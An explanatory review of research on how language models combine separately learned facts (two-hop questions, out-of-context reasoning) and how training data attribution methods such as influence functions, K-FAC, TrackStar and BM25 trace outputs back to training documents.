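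Across 17 groups of invented facts, the model answered over 99% of the first hops correctly, about 65% of the second hops and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it could always combine the facts it recalled, it would have answered close to 65% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it succeeded in roughly three of every ten cases where it could recall both facts. This is good evidence that the model combined separately learned facts, because Nadia appears only in the fine-tuning data, which never connects her with the creator of Scala.

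### Conclusions drawn from many documents

Answering two-hop questions is one kind of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion that its training documents do not state, without having those documents in the prompt. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced the idea in *Taken out of Context* (2023). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that a model prompted as Pangolin then acted on the description and replied in German.

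In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on many documents that each contained only part of the evidence for a fact and never stated it. Distances from an unnamed city to other cities would be such evidence, since one distance fits many cities but several together identify the right one. The models could infer the fact and use it in tasks unlike those in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) later found that models trained to choose risky options could, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky.

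*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies both results as inductive out-of-context reasoning, the ability to infer a pattern common to many training examples. It also discusses evidence that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data show which sources are reliable.

The way training works may explain why models can infer an unnamed city but not the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Treating the unnamed city as Paris makes every distance easier to predict, so all the documents push the weights in the same direction. But linking Russ to Showing doesn't help the model predict either the sentence about his marriage or the one about Hay's birthplace. Training therefore doesn't encourage that link, and the model has to make the connection when it answers the question.

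*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) argues that a model can sometimes combine facts learned in different documents because pretraining builds structures in the network that can draw out the implications of a fact, even one learned later in fine-tuning. A model that learns which city an invented person lives in could then use what it already stores about the city. Balesni and colleagues based their test with Nadia on this set-up, which had covered only one type of link, such as from a person to a city. Their 20% average across many types of link suggests that the effect is general but far from reliable.

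### Learning to chain facts from scratch

Researchers can examine the failures more closely in small models whose entire training data they control. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-hop examples, all built from the same 95% of the facts. Those facts are "practised" here, and the remaining 5%, which appeared only on their own, are "unpractised".

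The model eventually answered all new two-hop questions in which both facts were practised. Later in training, it also began to answer those in which only the first fact was unpractised. When the second fact was unpractised, it stayed near chance no matter how long training continued, even though it had learned the fact itself.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced the difference to how the computation is divided among the layers. By layer 5, the model had formed a representation of the bridge entity. They replaced it with one the model had formed for the same entity while processing a different fact. As training continued, the model answered correctly more often despite the swap, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. It had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, which explains why it could answer questions whose first fact it had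 not practised combining with another.

For a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a fact themselves, which they had learned to do only for practised facts. When the researchers trained just the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts from internal representations, without any new two-hop examples, accuracy rose substantially. This intervention makes their explanation more convincing than the layer measurements alone would.

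They also built a looped model, which runs its input through the same layers twice so that the second lookup can use the layers that performed the first. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the same design reached 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

### Accuracy that rises and then declines

Most controlled studies of this kind train a model to predict only the answer to each question, whereas ordinary pretraining trains it to predict every word in the text. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They created two separate groups of 500 entities and trained models on all the single facts about both groups, but on two-hop sentences about only one. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other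 group, whose facts had never appeared in two-hop sentences during training.

A standard transformer and two existing looped designs never got more than 1.2% right. Zhang and Chen therefore designed their own looped models, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, much as if the model had written the entity's name. When the training loss covered only the answers, the best versions reached nearly 100% and stayed there. Only one of these also worked with next-token training. Its average accuracy over six runs rose to 78%, then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%.

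The model still answered every single-fact question about the test group correctly and usually found the right bridge entity, but it had become worse at using that entity in the second hop. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

To find the cause, Zhang and Chen changed what the model had to predict before the answer. After "the mother of Russ's", a two-hop sentence can continue with any of several relations, and the model must predict which one comes next. They first trained the model to give the possible next words equal probability at such points, instead of training it on the word that actually came next. This removed accidents of the training sample, but accuracy still declined. When they also limited training on the two-hop sentences to the answers, accuracy stayed at 99–100% in all six runs. Predicting the other words in those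 sentences had therefore contributed to the decline, but how it harms the second hop is unknown.

These models are tiny and were trained on only one sentence template, so the same decline may not occur in large language models. But the result shows that a model can lose the ability to combine two facts while still recalling both, so a recall test would not detect the loss.

### When the prompt contains every fact

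Models can also fail to combine facts when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more, each described only as born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt was about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

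Most models stayed within five percentage points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on one trillion tokens, reached about 50%, the score expected from solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Transformers of every size could not reliably follow a link from one person to another, even though, with the same amount of unrelated text, they correctly answered at least 99.5% of questions about a birth year stated directly in the prompt.

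Balesni and colleagues had more success with facts in the prompt, but they used a version of Llama 3 8B that had far more pretraining and had also been trained to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining and did not let them write out any steps. Allen-Zhu's result is therefore weak evidence about the limits of current commercial models. It matters here because some failures on two-hop questions about stored facts may be failures of composition in general, which better storage or recall would not fix.

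### Shortcuts and associations

The model may have succeeded without performing two lookups. If Russ, Hay and Showing appear in that order in one document, ordinary next-token training can link Russ directly to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is why facts from the same document were easier to combine. The test meets the definition of integration because no document stated where Russ's spouse was born, but each document contained everything needed for the answer. Putting unrelated text between the two facts could reduce accuracy.

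Direct links also seem common for real facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 3B for the intermediate answer on questions it got right. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the translation did, but they found no sign of the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the intermediate answer tended to be absent where a single fixed shift could turn the input's vector into roughly the final answer's vector (r² = 0.65).

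The model may have used the director even though their method did not detect him, since the method finds only representations that resemble the model's output vocabulary. But a second method gave similar results. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared, so a right answer is little evidence of how the model reached it. A single model can also use both routes. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found true two-hop processing alongside shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

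Shortcuts can therefore explain many right answers about well-known people and films, but not the answers about Nadia, because no text linked her to anything but Scala.

### Where and in what form each fact is available

Another explanation is that the second fact sits too low in the network. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would sit below the second in about half the pairs, so models should get about half of all two-hop questions right. Balesni and colleagues observed chance accuracy instead. They also tried to force this order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. The model still failed. Training in stages also reduced accuracy on the single facts, which weakens this test, but the order of the layers is unlikely to be the whole problem.

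Training layer 10 to represent the bridge entity at the right point in the question also did not help. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to combine facts because they may represent an entity differently as an output than as an input. A model that learns that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs Hay as an input to look up Hay's birthplace. Zhang and Chen's experiments support this idea. In one test, they passed the bridge entity to the second loop as an internal state instead of a token embedding. The model identified the right entity for at least 99.9% of the questions but answered no more than 3% of them correctly.

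The results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their standard model, the layer 5 representation of the bridge entity was almost unrelated to the one the first layer forms when the text names the entity (a cosine similarity of about 0, where 1 means the same direction). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. A second lookup therefore seems to need both a suitable layer and a bridge entity in a form that layer can use.

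This still doesn't explain the difference between Russ and Nadia. The model learned the first fact in each case through fine-tuning, so it presumably had to turn an output into an input both times.

### Practice with similar compositions

The remaining explanation is that a model can combine facts only if training has given it practice. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by extending the biography experiment. Each of 100,000 invented people also had a friend and an enemy. Every person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, but only some also appeared in pretraining text that combined facts, such as a sentence giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. The friends and enemies of the other people never appeared in such text either.

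After fine-tuning on two-hop questions, a GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 76% of such questions about people who had appeared in combined facts but not in the fine-tuning data. For people who had never appeared in a combined fact, accuracy was 1–2% under all nine ways of writing the additional text. The model that reached 76% also correctly answered 82% of the single-fact questions about these people, so poor recall cannot explain the low accuracy. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions did not carry over to three-hop questions either, and accuracy on those was at most 2% for everyone.

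The 76% is weaker evidence of integration than it looks, because the model could recall the birthday of a person's friend without combining anything if pretraining included a sentence about it. Consistent with this, additional text that always named the friend did not help. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general method.

They conclude that exposure to combined facts is necessary, but the result for Nadia shows that this cannot be true of every entity in the question, since she had never appeared in a combined fact. Scala probably had, because many pretraining documents refer to a language indirectly and then say something about it. The table compares the experiments by whether training combined each fact with others.

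| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, standard model | practised | practised | 100% |
| Same model | unpractised | practised | partial success, late in training |
| Same model | practised | unpractised | near chance |
| Same model | unpractised | unpractised | near chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, both facts invented | unpractised | unpractised | chance |
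| Balesni and colleagues, first fact invented | unpractised | probably practised | about 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues, people never in combined facts | unpractised | unpractised | 1–2% |

Standard models, then, can combine a new first fact with a second fact if they have had practice using the second fact from an internal representation of its subject. This also fits the structures that Feng and colleagues describe, and perhaps the Pangolin result. The link from Pangolin to German was new, but the model had often written German in response to many kinds of cues during pretraining.

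Scala also differs from Hay in that the model learned about it in pretraining and from far more text. Pretraining alone is not enough, because Karmim and colleagues' models also learned their facts that way and still failed. But the amount and variety of text could matter separately from practice. To test this, researchers could invent a programming language, train two models on text that describes it equally often, and add sentences that refer to the language through its users to only one model's training data. If practice is what matters, only that model should be able to answer questions about a new user's favourite language.

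The amount of practice also seems to matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' looped model succeeded on unpractised facts after training on about seven two-hop examples for each practised fact. A similar looped model failed when Zhang and Chen trained it on two or four examples per practised fact. Balesni and colleagues used only one two-hop fact for every two single facts, so their negative result may partly reflect too little training in chaining facts. Allen-Zhu reports that a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters, helped by extra connections between neighbouring tokens, learned to follow links in a prompt almost perfectly after training on many examples. Most of the much larger models trained on web text stayed near chance on a simpler task.

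If this explanation is right, whether a model can answer a question about Anya's employer depends more on the employer than on Anya. Web text often refers to Meta by a description, such as "the company that owns Instagram", and then says something about it, which gives the model practice at connecting the description to facts about Meta. The model would get no such practice with a small firm that has its own page and a few mentions elsewhere. It could recall that Anya worked there and where the firm is based, but still be unable to name the city where her employer is based unless it first wrote down the firm's name.

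## What it means for a training example to be responsible for an output

A training example can be called responsible for an output because it states the answer, because it resembles the query (the question together with the model's answer), or because the model would have behaved differently without it. For example, a model may be able to name the city where Anya's employer is based only because it learned to handle indirect descriptions of companies from many other documents. Those documents are partly responsible for the answer, even though none of them mentions Anya.

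In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment, these meanings apply to different training examples. In the version with celebrities, the only text about Anya is one biography, which gives her employer as Meta. The fine-tuning questions about where celebrities worked resemble a question about Anya much more closely than her biography does, but they don't contain her employer. The celebrities' biographies don't mention Anya or look like questions, but without them models could rarely answer questions about people like her. However, leaving out any single one of these 500,000 biographies would probably make no noticeable difference.

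A search engine can find text that states an answer or resembles a query. Researchers who use training data attribution usually want to find the examples that helped cause an output, whether their goal is to study how a model reasons, choose better training data or find the source of an error.

### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct causal test is to remove one training example, train the model again and compare the results. For a training example z and a query q, the leave-one-out effect is

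loss on q after retraining without z − loss on q after training on all the data

A positive effect means z helped. For instance, if removing a document lowered the probability of "Meta" from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss would rise from about 0.11 to 0.69, an effect of about 0.59. The model might still answer "Meta", so an example can have an effect without determining the answer.

Testing each sentence in a corpus of 200 million by retraining without it would require 200 million retrainings, so researchers estimate the effect of removing a sentence instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the usual method, the influence function, to Frank Hampel's 1974 work on how sensitive statistical estimates are to single data points. The method estimates the effect of giving one example very slightly more or less weight in training, then extrapolates to the effect of removing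 it.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Each example's gradient pulls the weights in some direction, and at the minimum these pulls cancel out. Removing an example z removes its pull, so the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again.

How far they shift depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It gives how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move, and so how strongly the training data hold the weights in place in each direction. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on z, and g_q the gradient of the loss on the query. Removing z takes g_z / n out of the average gradient, and a shift of Δ in the weights changes that average by about HΔ. The pulls balance again when HΔ = g_z / n, which gives

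Δ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g_z

The query's gradient then translates the shift into a change in the query's loss:

estimated effect of removing z = (1/n) · g_qᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_z

An example gets a high score if removing it would move the weights in a direction that makes the query's answer less likely. Researchers often leave out the factor 1/n, since it doesn't affect the ranking of examples.

A model with a single weight, m, is small enough to check by hand. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, it predicts m every time, and the loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(x − m)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so m = 3. The gradient for x is m − x, which is −3 for the number 6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever m does. The formula therefore predicts that removing 6 would change m by

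(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1

from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 actually gives 1.5.

Now take 4 as the query. Its loss is 0.5 when m = 3 and 3.125 when m = 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect is 2.625. The query's gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, and the formula gives

(1/3) × (−1) × 1 × (−3) = 1

The estimate has the right sign but is much too small, for two reasons. The formula uses the curvature of all three examples, although only two remain after the removal, so it underestimates how far m moves. It also assumes that the query's loss changes linearly with m, but the loss gets steeper as m moves away from 4. Moving m to 2 would raise the loss by 1.5, and the further move to m = 1.5 adds the remaining 1.125.

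Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With 100 copies of each number, the mean is still 3, but removing one of the 6s moves it only to about 2.99. The query's loss rises by 0.01008, and the formula predicts 0.01. One example among 300 contributes little to the curvature, and the loss is almost a straight line over such a short distance.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ran the same check on a logistic regression model trained to classify handwritten digits from 55,000 images. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining, but the loss of a logistic regression model has a much simpler shape than that of a language model.

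### Approximating the Hessian

For a language model with 125 million weights, the Hessian has about 16 quadrillion entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. Practical methods therefore replace it with something simpler. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these methods.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian. It gives an example a high score if its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's, meaning that a weight change that helps with one also helps with the other. In the toy case, leaving out the Hessian would not change the scores, because the Hessian is 1. In a language model, some directions affect almost every sentence, such as those that control punctuation. Many examples constrain the weights along these directions, so adding or removing one has little effect. Without the inverse Hessian to discount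 these directions, GradSim counts them in full.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar, which discounts directions that are common among the gradients of training examples and queries. Estimating the discount from gradients takes one pass over the training data, but common gradient directions correspond only loosely to the curvature of the loss.

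K-FAC approximates the curvature more directly. It treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. It can then replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small ones together have about 10 million. A variant called EK-FAC adds a correction that made little difference in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues.

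Their versions of all three methods also compress the gradients with random projections and scale them to the same length. The scaling prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating every ranking. It also turns each score into a similarity measure that ranges from −1 to 1, so the score no longer predicts how much the loss would rise.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied several such methods to models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. But its speed tests covered only 512 training sequences at a time, and scoring a whole pretraining corpus still takes a lot of computation.

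### Other ways to estimate the effect

One alternative is to train many models on different subsets of the data and work out each example's contribution from the results. Suppose there are three examples, A, B and C, and the query's loss rises by 3 when A and B are left out of training, by 2 when A and C are left out, and by 1 when B and C are left out. If the effects are additive, A contributes 2, B contributes 1 and C contributes nothing. This method requires no gradients or Hessian, but it requires a lot of training and depends on the effects being additive.

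With millions of examples, researchers can't test enough subsets to determine every contribution this way. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that only a few examples matter for any one query. Its largest experiment uses 1,000 subsets to estimate the contributions of about 11.4 million examples. To avoid retraining, the method learns a small adjustment to a fixed model's internal states for each subset, which imitates the effect of further training on that subset. It predicted how models respond to changes in the training data better than earlier methods did. But the adjustments only imitate training, so the results still need to be checked against retrained models.

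Trajectory methods instead follow an example's effect through the training run. They start at the step where the model trained on the example and estimate how the resulting change in the weights grows or fades with each later step. They don't require training to have reached a minimum. They also estimate something more specific, which is how the final model would differ if that one step had skipped the example and everything else, including the data order, had stayed the same.

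Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured that difference by repeating the training. They found that existing methods assume models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simple algorithm, but developers nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. That is discouraging for pretraining, where a model may go through hundreds of thousands of steps after it reads a document.

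### Problems with the target itself

For most language models, even an exact calculation of the influence formula would not give the leave-one-out effect, because the derivation assumes a single minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose the toy model predicted a + b instead of m. Any two weights that add up to 3 would fit equally well, so the loss would be flat in the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount, and the Hessian would have no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that large networks have many such equivalent solutions, and that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the original formula is undefined for these networks.

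The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never curves downwards, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, and to add a small number λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. In the toy model with two weights, damping of 0.1 makes the calculation possible and changes the predicted shift in a + b only from 1 to about 0.95. But Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that in a neural network the modified formula answers a different question. It starts from the trained weights and estimates which new weights would minimise

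change in outputs on the training data + ε · (loss on z) + (λ/2) · (distance from the old weights)²

when ε is slightly above or below zero. This is how the existing model would respond if z pushed it a little while everything else held it in place. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopted this interpretation when they applied the method to large language models. It may be the more useful question for someone who wants to make a model forget a document. It does not establish what a model would have learned if it had never read the document.

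Random variation between training runs also makes the leave-one-out effect hard to measure. Two models trained on the same data can differ because of their random starting weights or the order in which they saw the data. If the loss on the question about Anya typically varies by 0.2 between runs, and removing one document changes it by 0.001 on average, the difference after a single retraining would be almost entirely due to chance. Measuring the effect would take tens of thousands of runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose estimating how an example changes the distribution of outputs across runs. Some examples change this distribution a lot without changing its average. They also derive influence functions from this approach without assuming that the loss is convex, which justifies the formula better than the original derivation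 does.

The effect of removing a group of examples can also differ from the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. With 100 copies each of 1, 2 and 6 in the toy model, removing a single 6 raises the query's loss by about 0.01, so the effects of all 100 add up to about 1. But removing all the 6s together leaves a mean of 1.5 and raises the loss by 2.625. The difference can be much larger for facts. If five biographies state where Anya worked, any four may be enough for the model to learn it. Each biography then has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, although the model could not have learned the fact without the group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore compares estimates of a group's effect with how the model changes when the weight of the whole group changes at once.

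### A test with known evidence

These objections don't settle how well influence functions work in practice. Most earlier studies of pretraining checked whether the highest-ranked examples seemed relevant, but didn't show that the model had learned the behaviour from such examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to show this before testing the rankings.

They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, removed the sentences that contained it, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. If only the first model gave the right answer to a query, they attributed the answer to the removed sentences. Finally, they tested whether influence scores could find such sentences in a sample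 of about five million.

For grammar, the models had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself". For facts, the models had to pick the right answer from 5 to 60 options in each of three wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues included only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus. For each fact that the first model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences.

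The main ranking scored each training sentence by its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one, which should cancel out whatever the two answers have in common. The table gives results for the largest models. Its last column shows the share of relevant sentences among the ten ranked highest by the best of the three methods.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Relevant sentences in top ten |
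|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

These results are far better than chance, since sentences that mention both entities of a fact make up a tiny fraction of the sample. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact don't mention both. Even those that do may not state the fact, because a sentence about a flight from Warsaw to another Polish city would also count. The shares of 35% and 26% are therefore generous estimates of how often the methods find a statement of the fact.

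K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim was usually the weakest, though on questions such as "Which girls ran?" it found 37% against TrackStar's 15%. For two of the patterns ("himself" and "anymore"), the methods did well only when comparing with a wrong sentence. Someone explaining an ordinary output usually has no such sentence.

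### What the other top-ranked examples were

Many of the grammar examples that counted as misses were still related to the query. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies of such indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned the pattern from related ones. But Oba and others (2024) found that models learned grammatical properties of invented words only from direct examples, not from indirect ones.

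Sindlinger and colleagues examined K-FAC's top-ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb (such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."), and most of these mentioned a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments rank highly because of how the gradients are scaled, which gives one name in a very short text a lot of weight.

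A sentence that mentions only Paris can still make "Paris" more likely as an answer to many questions. That could be enough for a model to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. The scoring may also be too strict, because it counts single-entity sentences as misses when an influence method finds them. Sindlinger and colleagues removed many of these sentences before training the second model, so their removal may be part of the reason it lost a fact.

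Accuracy on facts fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, but this net figure understates the effect of removing the sentences. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts, and the second model got 261 of these wrong, or about 40%. It also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed, which offset much of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some of these gains came from wrong options becoming less likely. If Warsaw rarely appears in the training data, for example, the model is less likely to choose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

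The model still got the remaining 398 facts right after the removal. It may have guessed some from how common each option is in general or inferred them from related facts, and the filter may have missed some names. This agrees with Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that documents mentioning both entities don't fully explain what models recall.

The 158 gains also make the recovery test less certain. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and with the data in a different order, so some answers probably changed from right to wrong by chance. The removed sentences were not the reason those answers had been right, so we should not expect an influence method to find them. Training several models with and without the sentences would show which answers consistently depend on them.

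The experiment also doesn't show whether the single-entity sentences with high scores mattered more than other mentions of the same entity. One could test this by removing the highest-ranked sentences for a fact, removing the same number chosen at random in a control run, and retraining several times. If only the first removal lowered accuracy, K-FAC would have identified a cause that a search for statements of the fact would miss.

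### Why keyword search can do better

Fact tracing means finding the training passages that support a fact. The standard comparison is BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, even though BM25 uses no information about the model.

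The task suits keyword search because a passage that states where Anya worked will usually contain both her name and her employer's, and few other passages will. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 also found relevant sentences for "himself" 100% of the time, because a single word identified the pattern. It did worse than the influence methods on "There are few cars" and "I'm not playing anymore".

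The influence methods have their own weakness, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* using invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that each return a constant value and made-up rules for sorting objects, so only these documents could have taught the model the answers. They varied how many documents stated each fact and whether others imitated the wording of the query without containing the answer.

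An influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had only one, but when each had 50, it placed less than a tenth of them among its top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and documents that imitated the query made both methods worse. BM25 did well throughout, though Yu and colleagues note that their unusual function names were very strong clues for it.

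They trace much of the problem to the gradient of the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the actual next token. This gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds −log(p / (1 − p)), by

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

If a trained model gives "Meta" a probability of 0.99 in Anya's biography, the factor is 0.01. A less important word with a probability of 0.3 has a factor of 0.7. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less the word that states it contributes to the document's score. The score also combines all the words in a document, so unrelated words can outweigh the few relevant ones.

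The inverse Hessian could in principle correct for this, since the curvature shrinks along with the gradient. In a model with one weight that controls only this prediction, the gradient at p = 0.99 is 0.01 in size and the curvature is 0.0099, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives about 1. But damping of 0.1 raises the divisor to 0.1099, and the result falls to about 0.09. Damping makes the formula usable, but it can also make the formula miss examples that the model has learned almost perfectly.

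Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function and misleading imitations, this raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Across six methods, the average improvement was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

### Is it a fault to miss the supporting passage?

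Keyword search is usually better than an influence method for finding out whether the training data contain evidence for an answer, and an influence method that misses a passage clearly stating the answer has failed at that task. A low score for that passage may still be correct if the aim is to find what caused the output. Removing one passage changes little when many others state the same fact, and the model may also have got the answer right for another reason.

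This defence applies to only some of the misses. Yu and colleagues tested the causal claim on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how much its accuracy on the facts fell. A better ranking should cause a larger drop. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with the standard version of TRAK and by 40% with the log-odds gradient. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% with both changes. The standard methods had therefore missed documents that affected the model's accuracy, which are the documents they were meant to find.

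Keyword search, by contrast, could find Anya's biography immediately, but a question about her would not lead it to the celebrity biographies that enabled the model to recall her employer. A leave-one-out calculation would probably miss them too, since each has almost no effect by itself. Their effect is visible only when someone removes the whole group and retrains the model.

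## Looking up facts versus applying procedures

A model that answers (7 − 4) × 7 correctly may have stored the results of common calculations, or it may have learned a method that works for any numbers. Looking up a stored result would be much like recalling where Anya worked. Applying a method requires procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do a kind of task.

These hypotheses make different predictions about which training data an answer depends on. If the model looks up results, its answer should depend heavily on a few documents that state 7 − 4 = 3 or 3 × 7 = 21, and these documents should matter little when the question is (5 + 6) × 10. If the model applies a method, its answer should depend slightly on many documents that work through calculations with brackets, using different numbers, and the same documents should help with similar questions. Researchers have tested these predictions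 with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document raised the probability of an answer.

### Influential documents in small and large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues compared the training documents that most influenced the same outputs in models of different sizes. One output solved a word problem about Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million parameters, a highly ranked document was a legal text about the clips on an elevator that fell. For a model with 52 billion, the top document solved a trigonometry problem, and the next one worked out the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

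Another output completed a search algorithm whose variables were called A, B, C and D. One of the most influential documents for the small model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one for the large model contained the same algorithm in another programming language, with different variable names. Grosse and colleagues picked this document because it was interesting, and the small model's 100 most influential documents also contained real code. But across many outputs, they found that the influential documents for small models tended to share words with the output, while those for large models tended to share its subject or method.

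The results were different for simple facts. When the models completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the top 100 documents often stated that fact, regardless of model size.

The influence was also widely spread. Few documents had a score above 0.1, which corresponds to making the whole output about 10% more probable. Grosse and colleagues conclude that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of documents. Even so, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output.

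### Comparing recall with reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare the two kinds of question directly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) sampled from the models' shared training data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out the steps. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step sums for the smaller model and linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91, for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues used only problem types that the model solved at least 80% of the time.

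They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. They found the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. The models got half of the factual questions wrong, which might have lowered these shares, since a document with the right answer need not support a wrong one. For reasoning questions, they found a full set of steps only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

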